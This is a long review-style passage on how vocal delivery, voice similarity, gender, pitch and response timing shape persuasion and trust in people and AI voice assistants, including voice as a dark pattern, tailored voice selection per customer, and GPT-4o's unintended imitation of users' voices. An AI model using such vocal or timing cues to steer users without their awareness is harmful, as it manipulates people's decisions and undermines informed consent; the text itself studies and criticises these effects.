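The evidence for this is weaker than three experiments would suggest. Only the two Canadian differences in the table are statistically significant on their own. The general pattern, in which intonation had opposite effects for strong and weak arguments, was only just significant in Spain (*p* = 0.042). Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did not preregister any of the experiments, and an unpublished fourth one did not show the pattern on its own, although the pattern held when they pooled all four. They also assumed that their listeners were paying moderate attention and did not compare them with more or less attentive ones.

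Nearly all of these results concern attitudes. The first experiment also asked people whether they would vote for the tax or collect signatures for it, and intonation did not affect their answers. In Britain, intonation did affect the answers when 75 percent of the sentences were altered, but saying that one would collect signatures is much easier than collecting them.

Even if the pattern is real, it offers little protection when a system gives no reasons. If an assistant says only "It is safe to take these together", the user has to go by how sure it sounds, however closely she listens. She would be better protected if the assistant explained which ingredients the medicines contain and why they don't interact, since a confident voice might then draw her attention to a gap in the explanation.

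### Speaking faster

In 1976, Miller, Maruyama, Beaber and Valone reported that faster speakers seemed more credible and were more persuasive, a result that later work complicated. They recorded trained speakers talking faster or slower. A person who speeds up may also become louder or change pitch, so listeners may be responding to those changes rather than to pace.

Later experiments had mixed results. In *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) sort them into studies where fast speech helped persuasion, hurt it or made no clear difference. Fast talkers often seem more intelligent and knowledgeable, but they can also seem condescending, or less kind and dependable. In the recordings that Van Zant and Berger analysed, pace had no detectable effect on attitudes.

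Fast speech can also leave listeners too little time to think. Smith and Shaffer (1995), in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, played people strong or weak arguments at 180 or 220 words per minute, and found that people distinguished less between the two kinds of argument at the faster speed. Falling intonation had the opposite effect. Both cues can make a speaker sound confident, but speed can also make a sentence harder to follow, while a lower pitch on the last word doesn't. A company with a poor offer would therefore have more to gain from fast speech than from falling intonation.

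Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested a wider range of speeds in six studies with 3,958 people. They changed the pace by computer and kept other features of the voice the same. In the first study, 332 students heard a recording at one of four speeds, from 35 percent slower than the original to 13 percent faster. Across the six studies, faster speech made the speaker sound more confident and got people to think more about the message, but only up to a point, after which these gains levelled off or reversed. Very slow speech may bore people, and very fast speech may be hard to follow or make the speaker sound anxious.

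A curve of this shape could explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Most of them compared only two speeds, and two points on a curve with a peak can show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on where they lie. But this also makes the curve easy to fit to results after the fact. It will be more useful when researchers can predict where the peak is for a particular listener and topic. For example, a student revising a familiar subject can probably follow much faster speech than a patient hearing about a new diagnosis.

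Telephone surveys provide some evidence about real decisions. Benki and colleagues studied what helped recruiters persuade people to take part. Christie Nicholson of *Scientific American* reports that recruiters did best at about three and a half words per second, or 210 words per minute, and worse when they spoke much faster or slower. This fits the idea of a peak, but recruiters who talk at a comfortable pace may also be better at the job in other ways, so their pace may not be what persuaded people. Varying the pitch made no difference in this study, but an older study of telephone interviewers, by Oksenberg, Coleman and Cannell, found that those with a more varied pitch got more people to agree. The evidence on pitch therefore conflicts even within the same kind of phone call.

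### Synthetic voices as dark patterns

A *dark pattern* is a design that tricks or pushes users into doing something that benefits the designer, such as a subscription that users can start with one click but must call to cancel. Most research on dark patterns concerns what people see on a screen. Researchers studying voice interfaces have mainly looked at what an assistant says and how the conversation proceeds, but a few have asked whether the sound of the voice could itself be a dark pattern.

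In 2024, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva studied how the fidelity of a synthetic voice (roughly, how good and lifelike it sounds) affects people's decisions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, credit them with suggesting that fidelity could act as a dark pattern, and that changes in pace and pitch might also be effective. Dubiel's earlier work with other colleagues had found that a synthetic voice in the style of a debater could seem more truthful, though that finding concerns how people perceive a voice rather than what they decide.

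Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of voices in Mandarin. They used a commercial speech engine to make a neutral female voice, like that of an ordinary assistant, and five others, each in a normal and an exaggerated version: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Their 36 participants used a website that imitated voice shopping and question answering. In one kind of task, participants heard several options and clicked on one. The researchers chose a target option in advance and counted how often people picked it. In question answering, the target was a false answer.

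People chose the target much more often when the voice was authoritative. In question answering, they chose it 22.7 percent of the time with the neutral voice and 77.3 percent with the normal authoritative voice. In shopping, the figures were 2.9 percent with the neutral voice, 35.3 percent with the normal authoritative voice and 61.7 percent with the exaggerated one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the largest change as an increase of 2,027.6 percent. The figure is a relative change, which divides the increase by the starting value:

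Shopping: (61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 = 20.276, or 2,027.6%

Question answering: (77.3 − 22.7) / 22.7 = 2.405, or 240.5%

The authoritative voice raised the target's share by almost the same amount in both tasks, 58.8 percentage points in shopping and 54.6 in question answering. The relative increase is more than eight times as large in shopping only because hardly anyone chose the shopping target with the neutral voice. The comparison also mixes two strengths of voice, exaggerated for shopping and normal for question answering. With the normal voice in both, the increase is smaller in shopping (32.4 points) than in question answering.

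The starting value of 2.9 percent probably represents one choice. Zhang and colleagues give no counts, but the three shopping percentages fit 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34, allowing for rounding. If those are the counts, the exact increase is 2,000 percent, and the reported figure is 2,027.6 percent because the starting value was rounded to 2.9. If one more person had clicked on the target with the neutral voice, the increase would have been 950 percent, and if one fewer had, it would have been undefined because the starting value would be zero. Either way, the change in percentage points would have moved by only about three points, which makes it a much better summary.

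An increase of more than 50 points is still far larger than the five points in Van Zant and Berger's experiment on choice. It is too large to be due to chance, so it needs another explanation.

Contrast is a likely factor. Zhang and colleagues seem to have played the target in the altered voice and the other options in the neutral one, so participants may have chosen the target partly because it stood out. One participant recalled wondering at first whether she had misheard, and then being sure that there was more than one voice. The experiment may be a fair test of an assistant that uses an authoritative voice only for sponsored products, but not of one that uses it for everything, because that would not create the same contrast.

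The wording may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the texts slightly to suit the voices, so the difference is not purely an effect of delivery. The normal authoritative voice was about 10 Hz lower than the neutral one and slower, as intended, but it was also noticeably noisier, so the voices differed in more than authority. The unusually low starting value also suggests that people had some reason to avoid the shopping target. If there were three options, as an illustration of the task suggests, someone choosing at random would pick it a third of the time.

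The participants were also nearly all in their early twenties, with an average age of 22.6, and the researchers recruited them by *snowball sampling*, in which participants bring in people they know. Zhang and colleagues found that age had little effect on how people responded and took this as evidence that the results generalise, but a sample with so little variation in age can't show that. Each person also heard many voices in about half an hour, so some may have guessed that the study was about voices, although the researchers saw no sign of suspicion. And because the website only imitated a shop, participants lost nothing by choosing the wrong product.

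It isn't clear how much people noticed the influence. In a preliminary study, 24 listeners identified the type of voice 72.2 percent of the time, but they could tell normal from exaggerated versions only 55.7 percent of the time, little better than guessing. In interviews after the main experiment, many participants said the voice had affected their decisions, and six said it often mattered more than the content. Yet Zhang and colleagues conclude that the manipulation often worked without people consciously detecting it. Both could be true if people noticed the voice but took it for ordinary salesmanship, as a few participants did.

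In the other tasks, participants rated how much they trusted a statement or how willing they were to buy something, and the effects were much smaller and sometimes negative. In the shopping task, the emotional voice raised intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale. But the baseline ratings for the different voice conditions ranged from 2.88 to 3.50, even though every baseline used the same neutral voice. The 0.64 increase is therefore about as large as differences that had nothing to do with the voice.

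When people wanted information, the emotional voice lowered the credibility of one set of answers from 4.41 to 3.47, and one participant explained that it made the information seem less objective. A friendly voice also reduced trust, and some people said it reminded them of a sales pitch. The exaggerated urgent voice lowered trust in answers from 4.78 to 3.85. In shopping, the normal urgent voice slightly raised people's intention to buy, but the exaggerated one lowered it below the starting value. One shopper said the urgency was motivating until it became too intense, and then it made them resist.

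## Similarity, gender and familiarity of the voice or face

A speaker's apparent identity also influences listeners. Before a caller has given any reasons, listeners have some idea of the caller's sex, age and background. A human salesman can talk faster or more warmly, but he makes every call in the same voice, while software can use a different voice for each customer. With a short recording or photograph of a customer, a company could also make the voice or face resemble hers, and an avatar can copy her head movements.

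Experiments suggest that people favour voices and faces that resemble their own, at least when they know little else about the speaker. A large experiment with AI callers found no overall difference between male and female voices, so gender seems to matter less than one might expect.

### Voices that resemble the listener's

*Timbre* is the quality that makes a violin and a flute sound different even when they play the same note at the same volume. Voices also differ in timbre, largely because people's throats and mouths differ in shape. In 2026, Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, and her colleagues published a study of whether people find a voice more persuasive when its timbre is close to their own. They measured the resemblance with techniques from voice recognition, according to *UC research*, a June news release from the University of Cincinnati. Voice recognition software typically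 turns each recording into a long list of numbers and treats two voices as similar if their lists are close. Hyun needs less than ten seconds of audio to analyse a voice.

The researchers first examined *Shark Tank*, an American television programme in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. Entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices resembled theirs. According to the release, the sample was more than 7,000 pitches over 14 seasons. That is more than 500 a season, far more than the programme shows, so the figure probably counts each investor's response to a pitch separately.

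This part of the study is correlational. People with similar voices may also be close in age or come from the same region, and an investor might back someone for those reasons. Hyun told Nautilus (*The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, 2026) that timbre still mattered after she and her colleagues controlled for gender and pitch. Those controls address the most obvious alternative explanation, but they don't rule out the effect of a shared background.

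The researchers then analysed more than 2,000 campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. They had no recordings of the people who gave money, so they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to an average voice. Campaigns with more average voices did better. This is also a correlation, and it concerns averageness rather than similarity to the listener. An average voice may sound familiar to many people without closely resembling any of their voices. The size of the effect is unclear, because the release gives the benefit as hundreds of dollars per contributor but describes it as a rise in the "success rate", which would be a percentage.

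The four experiments are better evidence that resemblance itself persuades. Participants who listened to advertisements placed more trust in speakers who sounded familiar or similar to themselves. The strength of this evidence still depends on how the researchers produced the resemblance. If everyone hears the same few voices, people with ordinary voices will resemble more of the speakers, and they might be more trusting for some other reason. Researchers could rule this out by randomly assigning listeners to hear a version of a voice that is more or less similar to their own.

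None of the synthetic voices in the experiments sounded exactly like the participant. Hyun thinks a closer copy might seem creepy, particularly if customers learned that a company had done it on purpose, and many people dislike hearing recordings of themselves. She also told Nautilus that similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to evaluate what they hear.

Impersonation works differently. Nautilus describes how Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, wired $5,400 to a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter and played a recording of the daughter's panicked voice. Del Mastro paid because she believed her daughter was in danger, not because the voice was pleasantly familiar. A transcript of that call would contain the lie about the kidnapping, whereas a transcript of an advertiser's honest sales pitch in a voice resembling the customer's would show nothing unusual.

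### Faces blended with the voter's own

Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) tested the same idea with faces much earlier, in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*. They used morphing software, which lines up the features of two faces and mixes their shapes and colours in a chosen proportion, to make politicians look slightly like individual voters. Across three experiments, they made tailored images for more than 1,000 American voters, who did not know that their own faces had been used.

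In the experiment on the 2006 race for governor of Florida, people from across the country saw Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, whom most of them did not know, and tended to prefer the candidate who looked like them. Another experiment, shortly before the 2004 presidential election, used George W. Bush and John Kerry. Independents and weak partisans preferred the candidate blended with their own face to the one blended with another voter's, but the resemblance did not affect the preferences of strong partisans. Blending both candidates was a sensible precaution because morphing can make a face look smoother and more attractive whoever it is mixed with.

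The third experiment used possible candidates for 2008, some of them famous and some not. Party and policy mattered far more than facial resemblance, which helped mainly the less familiar politicians. Good Authority's commentary on the research, *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, concludes that the results also show important limits on how much a candidate's appearance can affect elections. That seems right for a presidential race, in which voters have months to learn about the candidates, but an avatar selling insurance is more like the unknown candidates in Florida.

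These experiments compare different images of the same politician, so they support a causal claim more directly than the television pitches do. In Van Zant and Berger's experiments, a persuasive tone worked even though many listeners noticed it. But a voter who discovered her own features in a politician's photograph would probably feel tricked, so this form of influence may depend much more on people not noticing it.

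### GPT-4o's accidental imitations

An AI system can come to resemble its user without anyone planning it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI trained the model to use only certain preset voices and added a classifier that blocks any others.

OpenAI does not explain the cause, but the way it trained the model suggests one. The system message contained a sample of the voice the model was supposed to use, and OpenAI trained the model to answer in that voice. The user's speech was also part of the model's audio input, so the model could easily have copied the wrong speaker's voice, much as Chen and colleagues' model continued at a fast pace when given the fast opening of a sentence.

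Nobody has reported whether the imitation made GPT-4o more persuasive. A user would probably be alarmed if a chatbot suddenly spoke in her own voice, but she might not notice if its voice became only slightly more like hers. Hyun's experiments suggest that a partial resemblance could be enough to affect people.

### Male and female callers

Studies of human speakers have often found that women are less politically persuasive than men, although the evidence is mixed. The cause is hard to identify because men and women differ, on average, in phrasing as well as voice. Even trained actors struggle to keep such habits constant in a live conversation. Researchers can separate the two with synthetic voices, because the same language model can write the words for a male or a female voice.

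Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues used this method in a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports that they recruited about 4,300 American adults and asked them about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. They chose these topics because people tend to associate defence with men and care for the poor with women. For each topic, they combined the answers to three questions, such as whether the spending does more harm than good, into a single attitude score. Each person then had a phone call about one of the topics.

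Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a cascaded AI calling system in which GPT-4o wrote the replies and one of 14 synthetic voices spoke them. In each two- to three-minute call, the AI asked about the person's position and then argued for the opposite one.

The calls shifted opinions on average, but male and female voices were about equally persuasive. If half the participants heard a male voice and half a female one, the experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference as small as *d* = 0.09, which is smaller than any of the effects on attitudes that Van Zant and Berger found. People changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor, and women changed theirs more than men did. The researchers could not assign participants a gender, so something else that differs between men and women might explain why women changed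 their minds more.

GPT-4o responded to what each person said, so its words varied from call to call. If people had been ruder to the female voices, for example, the arguments they heard might have changed too. The experiment therefore measured the whole effect of giving a caller a male or female voice, which is what a campaign would care about, rather than the effect of delivery alone. The researchers had also told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. People who thought the voice was human might have reacted differently.

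An earlier summary on the research group's website, *The Sound of Persuasion*, also gives the overall result but adds that female voices faced "important penalties" when they took positions against gender stereotypes, while male voices did not. The published paper seems to keep this finding in a weaker form. It reports that female voices were slightly less persuasive in some cases when they argued for positions that people associate with men, but that this came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

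That caution is justified. Two topics with two sides each allow four comparisons between male and female voices. Even if gender made no difference, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Testing more subgroups raises that chance further.

*Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) gives some reason to take the idea seriously. Participants evaluated assistants doing stereotypically feminine or masculine tasks. Assistants that seemed very feminine had the highest credibility of all on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones. The task made no difference to the credibility of masculine assistants, so the penalty again fell only on feminine ones. But the study measured how credible the assistants seemed, and an assistant that seems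 less credible can still change just as many minds. The result also depends on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was, which the researchers could influence but not assign.

Some companies have tried to avoid stereotypes by offering voices that don't sound clearly male or female. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults, who rated products less favourably when the narrator had such a voice. The best explanation was that people rarely hear voices like these and feel uneasy when they do. This fits the advantage of average voices on Kickstarter. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the penalty should shrink as the voices become more common, whereas a penalty due to stereotypes might not.

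### Low-pitched candidates

Voting experiments consistently find that people prefer candidates with lower voices. Men's voices are usually much lower than women's, at roughly 85 to 180 Hz compared with 165 to 255 Hz, so one might expect male callers to persuade more people. The experiments therefore seem at first to contradict the result of the phone calls.

In *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023) ran one of these experiments in Turkey. They recorded three women and three men saying short sentences such as "Please vote for me", then used software to make a higher and a lower version of each recording, about 40 Hz apart. Participants chose between the two versions as if they were rival candidates. The lower voice won more votes, especially when the candidates were men, and people thought it sounded more competent and trustworthy.

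The researchers also measured how much a better policy could make up for a higher voice. The candidates promised to spend a certain amount per person on health or education, from 9,000 to 10,000 Turkish lira a year. The low-voiced candidate's promise became smaller in steps of 200 lira, until the lower voice no longer gave an advantage. Suppose a voter's support for a candidate rises by *b* for each extra lira and falls by *a* for each unit of pitch. A one-unit difference in pitch is then worth this much spending:

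Persistence of the pitch bias = *a* / *b*

The bias was five times as persistent for women candidates as for men, even though it was weaker for women when both candidates promised the same amount. This is possible because persistence also depends on *b*. Voters in the experiment responded less to policy when the candidates were women, so a better promise did less to help a woman with a higher voice. In an invented example, a lower voice adds 10 points of support for a man and 6 for a woman, while 200 lira of extra spending adds 10 points for a man but only 1.2 for a woman. A man with the higher voice would then need to offer 200 lira more to catch up, and a woman would need to offer 1,000 more.

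Real elections offer weaker support. Cinar and Kıbrıs cite a study of 51 presidential elections around the world in which lower voices had an advantage, and a study of the 2012 US House elections with broadly similar results. In the House elections, however, a higher voice helped candidates running against a woman. These results are correlational, and candidates differ in many ways besides pitch. Cinar and Kıbrıs also cite a study that found no correlation between politicians' pitch and their ability as leaders, which suggests that pitch is a poor guide for voters.

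The experiments on votes and on phone calls contradict each other less than they seem to. A voter who hears two recordings of the same words has almost no basis for choosing between them except pitch. Someone who talks to an AI for three minutes about defence spending hears several arguments and has no other caller to compare it with. A deep voice may also matter more when choosing a leader than when judging an argument, because voters may want a leader to seem strong. *Gendered Science Communication* (Liu, 2022), an undergraduate thesis with 645 participants, likewise found that a speaker's gender and pitch did not affect how much people changed their beliefs about climate change.

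These results suggest that a company might gain little in ordinary conversation by just making its assistant's voice deeper. The effect could be larger if the assistant presented several options and read the sponsored one in a lower voice, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with an authoritative voice also suggests.

### Choosing a voice for each customer

Opposite effects on different people can average out to zero. If half of a company's customers buy more from a male voice and the other half buy more from a female one, neither voice will be better overall, but the company can still sell more by matching the voice to each customer. A human sales team could do this only roughly, by passing calls between colleagues.

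Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, looked for such differences in five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot sales calls to real customers. They found no voice that was best for everyone. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, and the apparent age of the voice had no overall effect. The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call was on a weekday or at the weekend.

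With so many combinations to compare, some of these differences may be due to chance, and a pattern among one company's customers may not hold for another's. But a company can still exploit such differences by trying several voices on its own customers and keeping whichever sells most to each group, even if nobody there knows why it works.

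## Pauses, response speed and interruptions

A company can choose a voice for a customer before a call begins, but the timing of the conversation depends on what she says and when she stops talking. People reply to one another very quickly, and they infer a lot from small delays. Delay changes how people rate machines too. In some experiments it made a machine's answers seem more thoughtful, and in others less accurate. Most of these experiments used written messages, so they are only a rough guide to how people respond to a pause in speech.

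### How quickly people reply

People usually start to answer a question about a fifth of a second after it ends. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions of people. In all ten, people tended to avoid both long silences and talking over each other. The average gap before the answer to a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds (ms), with Japanese speakers the fastest at 7 ms and Danish speakers the slowest at 469 ms, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. An answer that starts before the question ends counts as a negative gap, so the Japanese average doesn't mean that people answered instantly. A later study of 24 languages found an average of only 59 ms, as *Human turn-taking development* reports.

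People can't work out an answer in 200 ms. In the laboratory, they take 600 ms or more just to name a picture, so in conversation they must start planning while the other person is still talking. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* adds the caveat that many turns in recorded conversations are backchannels or begin with a filler such as "um" or "well". These presumably need less planning, and a filler lets someone start speaking before knowing what to say.

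Quick replies make people feel that a conversation is going well. For *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (2022), Templeton, Chang and colleagues recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 people, most of whom had never met. People enjoyed conversations more and felt more connected when the gaps between replies were shorter. Their feelings depended more on the other person's reply speed than on their own.

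This could be because people who get on well reply faster, so Templeton and colleagues also altered the gaps between turns. They took six clips of about ten turns each and made versions with the gaps cut to a fifth of their length or doubled. The 450 listeners thought the same two people were enjoying themselves more and felt more connected when the gaps were shorter. A second sample gave the same result. This is good evidence that timing alone affects what an outsider believes about two speakers, although it doesn't show how much a quick reply affects the person who receives it.

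*Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (2023) examined gaps of more than two seconds in conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Strangers felt less connected as they entered a long gap, while friends felt more connected, and friends' gaps more often contained laughter. It isn't obvious whether someone who had talked to a chatbot every evening for a year would react to its silences as a stranger or as a friend would.

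### A pause before "yes"

People usually accept an invitation quickly and take longer to refuse one. In one exchange that linguists have analysed, a woman invited to coffee paused, gave a short laugh and said "well" before explaining that she had to stay near the phone. A listener could probably have guessed her answer from the way it began.

Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No*, measured this expectation by recording people's brain activity while they listened to short dialogues. A brain response associated with unexpected words was stronger for "no" than for "yes" when the answer came after 300 ms, but not when it came after 1,000 ms. Listeners seem to expect a quick answer to be "yes", and to stop expecting this as the silence goes on.

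A late "yes" can sound reluctant. In *How Long is Too Long* (2017), Kohtz and Niebuhr played 28 German listeners requests followed by a pause and an affirmative answer. The longer the pause, the less willing the speaker seemed, particularly for pauses over 600 ms. In *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution* (2023), Matzinger and colleagues had 100 Polish speakers rate replies such as "Okay, I can make you black coffee". Each reply came after a pause of 200 or 1,200 ms, according to *Length of speech pauses signals speakers' willingness to do others a favor* (2023).

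Matzinger and colleagues expected listeners to make allowances for pauses by foreigners, who may need longer to find the words. Listeners did so when judging how willing speakers were, but not when judging how knowledgeable or confident they were. Knowing an innocent explanation for a pause may therefore only partly protect listeners from its influence. A user who knows that her internet connection is slow might still think a voice assistant sounds unsure when it pauses.

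People also tend to see slower answers as less sincere, according to 14 experiments with 7,565 people in the United States, Britain and France (Ziano and Wang, 2021, *Slow lies*). In the final experiment, telling participants to ignore the delay reduced the effect but did not remove it (Neuroscience News, *Answer Quickly to Be Believed*).

In Brennan and Williams's work on trivia questions, listeners had less faith in an answer that followed an "um" than in one that followed a silent pause. An engineer who adds "um" to make a voice assistant sound natural may also make it sound less sure, regardless of how reliable its answers are.

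### When a machine is slow

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In most of them, participants imagined doing a job such as forecasting sales and read that a colleague, or an algorithm called StatCast, had made a prediction either "immediately" or "after a long pause". In one study, participants rated the accuracy of the colleague's predictions at 3.34 out of 7 when fast and 4.85 when slow. They rated the algorithm's at 4.91 when fast and 4.69 when slow.

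Participants thought both the colleague and the algorithm had put more effort into the slow predictions. But about 80 percent thought forecasting was hard for a person, and a similar share thought it was easy for an algorithm. They seem to have given only the colleague credit for the extra effort.

The algorithm's 0.22-point drop is small, but repeated delays had a larger effect. In another study, people rated 12 football predictions that were either all fast or all slow. The first slow prediction scored 0.44 points lower than the first fast one, and by the last prediction the gap was 0.78 points.

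In the final study, two hundred people saw StatCast's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a response time chosen at random. Fast predictions took about 1 to 3 seconds and slow ones about 11 to 13. Participants picked three predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. Of the 600 picks, 381 (63.5 percent) were fast predictions, although speed was unrelated to accuracy. Americans, who knew less about the English league, favoured the fast ones more than British participants did. The researchers abandoned a preregistered rule for excluding people who took too long, because it would have removed about half the sample.

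Participants in these studies read a description of the delay or saw it as a number instead of actually waiting, which may have drawn more attention to it than a real pause would. The dislike of slow algorithms also has exceptions. When told that a prediction was very difficult, people generally preferred a slow answer, and in a supplementary study they rated an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow.

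In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić proposes that managers use these results to adjust the response time of their software so that staff trust it more, because algorithmic predictions tend to be more accurate than human ones. This might improve decisions on average, but a constant speed, like a constantly confident tone, would not help staff spot a wrong prediction.

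Chatbot designers have often added delays to make their products seem human. Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied unnaturally fast. *Faster is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) tested delays that depended on how complex the messages were, using an online customer-service experiment. Users found the delayed chatbot more human and were more satisfied with it than with one that replied almost instantly.

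The same researchers later found that this depends on the user. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022), 202 people used a chatbot that replied either instantly or after a delay. The delay made people who had never used a chatbot feel more as though they were in contact with someone, but made those who had used one feel this less. The researchers could not randomly assign past experience, so some other difference between the two groups may explain the result. If experience is the cause, delays added to make a chatbot seem human will work on fewer people now than they did in 2018.

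Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested longer waits with a modern language model, GPT-4o, in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. The 240 participants used it for written tasks such as inventing a slogan or advising a colleague, and its answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

| Wait | Thoughtfulness of answers, 1–7 | Usefulness of answers, 1–7 |
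|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | no clear difference from the others |

People found a slower chatbot a little more thoughtful, but the wait had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the information, how many prompts they wrote or how often they copied the answers.

Few of these experiments measured persuasion. Gnewuch and colleagues cite one that did, from 1999, in which Moon found that medium response times were more persuasive than instant or long ones. That fits the idea that people want an answer to take about as long as the question deserves, but expectations of computers have changed a lot since then.

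### Why the results conflict

How people judge a delayed answer depends on whether they attribute the delay to effort, doubt or a fault. Many of Tan and colleagues' participants who noticed a delay thought the AI was deliberating. Others, mostly after the longest waits, suspected a bad connection or an inefficient model. Efendić and colleagues' participants saw no reason for a forecasting algorithm to need much time, so they did not give it credit for effort.

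Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass suggest in *Explaining the Wait* that earlier findings may conflict because users lacked the context to interpret the delay. A chatbot can supply some context by displaying a phrase such as "Analyzing your request..." while the user waits, and Tan and colleagues cite evidence that this increases trust. A voice assistant can similarly say "let me check". The phrase is informative if the assistant really is checking, but it would sound just as reassuring if the developer had added it only to fill the silence.

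The experiments also measured different things. A chatbot can seem more human without seeming more accurate, so the 2018 results of Gnewuch and colleagues don't contradict those of Efendić and colleagues. What people want from the conversation may matter too. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* notes that customers usually want a quick answer from customer service, while a moderate delay may suit a virtual companion.

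These results are even harder to apply to voice, because people expect faster replies in speech than in writing. The shortest wait in Tan and colleagues' experiment was two seconds, which is about ten times the usual gap between speakers on the phone and long enough for strangers to find awkward. A pause that makes a written answer seem thoughtful could therefore seem evasive in speech.

### Listening and speaking at the same time

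Older voice systems could not match human timing because they waited for 300 ms of silence before replying, which is longer than the average gap between turns in human conversation. Designers could shorten the wait, but the systems would then interrupt people more often when they paused to think.

Full-duplex systems such as GPT-Live avoid this trade-off because they decide many times a second whether to speak, instead of waiting for a fixed period of silence. OpenAI says that GPT-Live waits when the user pauses to think and listens quietly if asked. It can also keep talking while another model looks something up, so users may no longer hear a pause when a question is hard.

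Training can also shape a speech model's timing. Templeton and colleagues call quick replies an "honest signal" of connection, because a person can't consciously control a response that takes less than 250 ms. A person's quick reply is therefore some evidence that she has been following closely. A speech model doesn't have the same limit. Its developer could train it to reply in 150 ms because users like fast replies, and it would then seem just as engaged when it had misunderstood them.

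This could make an assistant seem attentive, and a well-timed "mhmm" may add to the impression. People preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in OpenAI's comparisons, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the preference to show how much timing contributed.

Good timing may also encourage users to keep talking. Therapists report using silence to encourage reflection, and a voice assistant that waits might likewise give a grieving man time to say what is really troubling him, but it might also lead him to tell a company more than he meant to. In the closest evidence from the chatbot experiments, Tan and colleagues found that delay did not change how many prompts people wrote. However, those people were doing set tasks in writing, which is very different from confiding in a voice assistant.

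A backchannel can also sound like agreement. "Mhmm" may mean "I'm listening" or "yes, that's right", and whoever hears it has to work out which from its tone and timing. If a person murmurs it after a false statement, the speaker can later ask what she meant, but a user may not think to ask an assistant. None of the delay experiments described here tested this, because their chatbots and algorithms gave no backchannels. Researchers could measure the effect by having an assistant murmur "mhmm" after a false statement for half the participants and stay silent for the rest, then asking everyone whether the statement was true.

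An AI assistant could hurry people into a decision by replying at once, asking another question straight away or cutting in. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people adjusted their pace to a computer's and made more mistakes when the computer was very fast. In Tan and colleagues' own experiment, people felt no more rushed when they waited two seconds for an answer than when they waited 20. But they could read the answers at their own pace, whereas someone on the phone to an AI sales assistant has to think while it talks.

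Even unintended interruptions can do harm. Suppose a woman tells an assistant, "I took these last year and they were fine", then pauses, about to add that they gave her a rash. If the assistant answers during the pause, she may never mention the rash, and the transcript would show a complete sentence and a sensible reply. If she interrupts the assistant instead, a transcript that keeps its full planned answer could include a warning she never heard.

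### One "mhmm" and one pause

Suppose a user with flu is talking to a full-duplex assistant. She believes that antibiotics kill the flu virus, which is false.

| Time | What happens | What an ordinary transcript records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–2.0 s | The user says that antibiotics kill the flu virus | Her words |
| 2.1 s | The assistant murmurs "mhmm" as she carries on | Possibly nothing |
| 2.0–7.0 s | She says she will finish last year's tablets and asks if she can take them with food | Her words, as part of the same message |
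| 7.0–7.2 s, or 7.0–8.2 s | Silence | Nothing |
| After the silence | The assistant says, "Yes, you can" | "Yes, you can" |

The assistant told her only that she can take the tablets with food, but because of the "mhmm", she could easily think it also confirmed that antibiotics work on flu. A careful reviewer would notice from the transcript that the assistant failed to correct her, but would not know that it had seemed to agree.

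The length of the silence could also change what she concludes. The "yes" will probably sound sure after 0.2 seconds, but after 1.2 seconds it may sound doubtful, and she might ask whether something is wrong. Or she might assume the assistant was checking, and so trust the answer more.

A voice system could record pauses by storing the start and end of every turn in milliseconds, like the transcripts Templeton and colleagues used to calculate gaps. It would also need a separate entry for each backchannel. Even then, the times on the company's server may differ from what the user heard. If the connection adds half a second, a gap of 0.2 seconds becomes 0.7, which is longer than the gap at which Kohtz and Niebuhr's listeners began to hear reluctance.

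## Gaze, gesture and distance in robots and avatars

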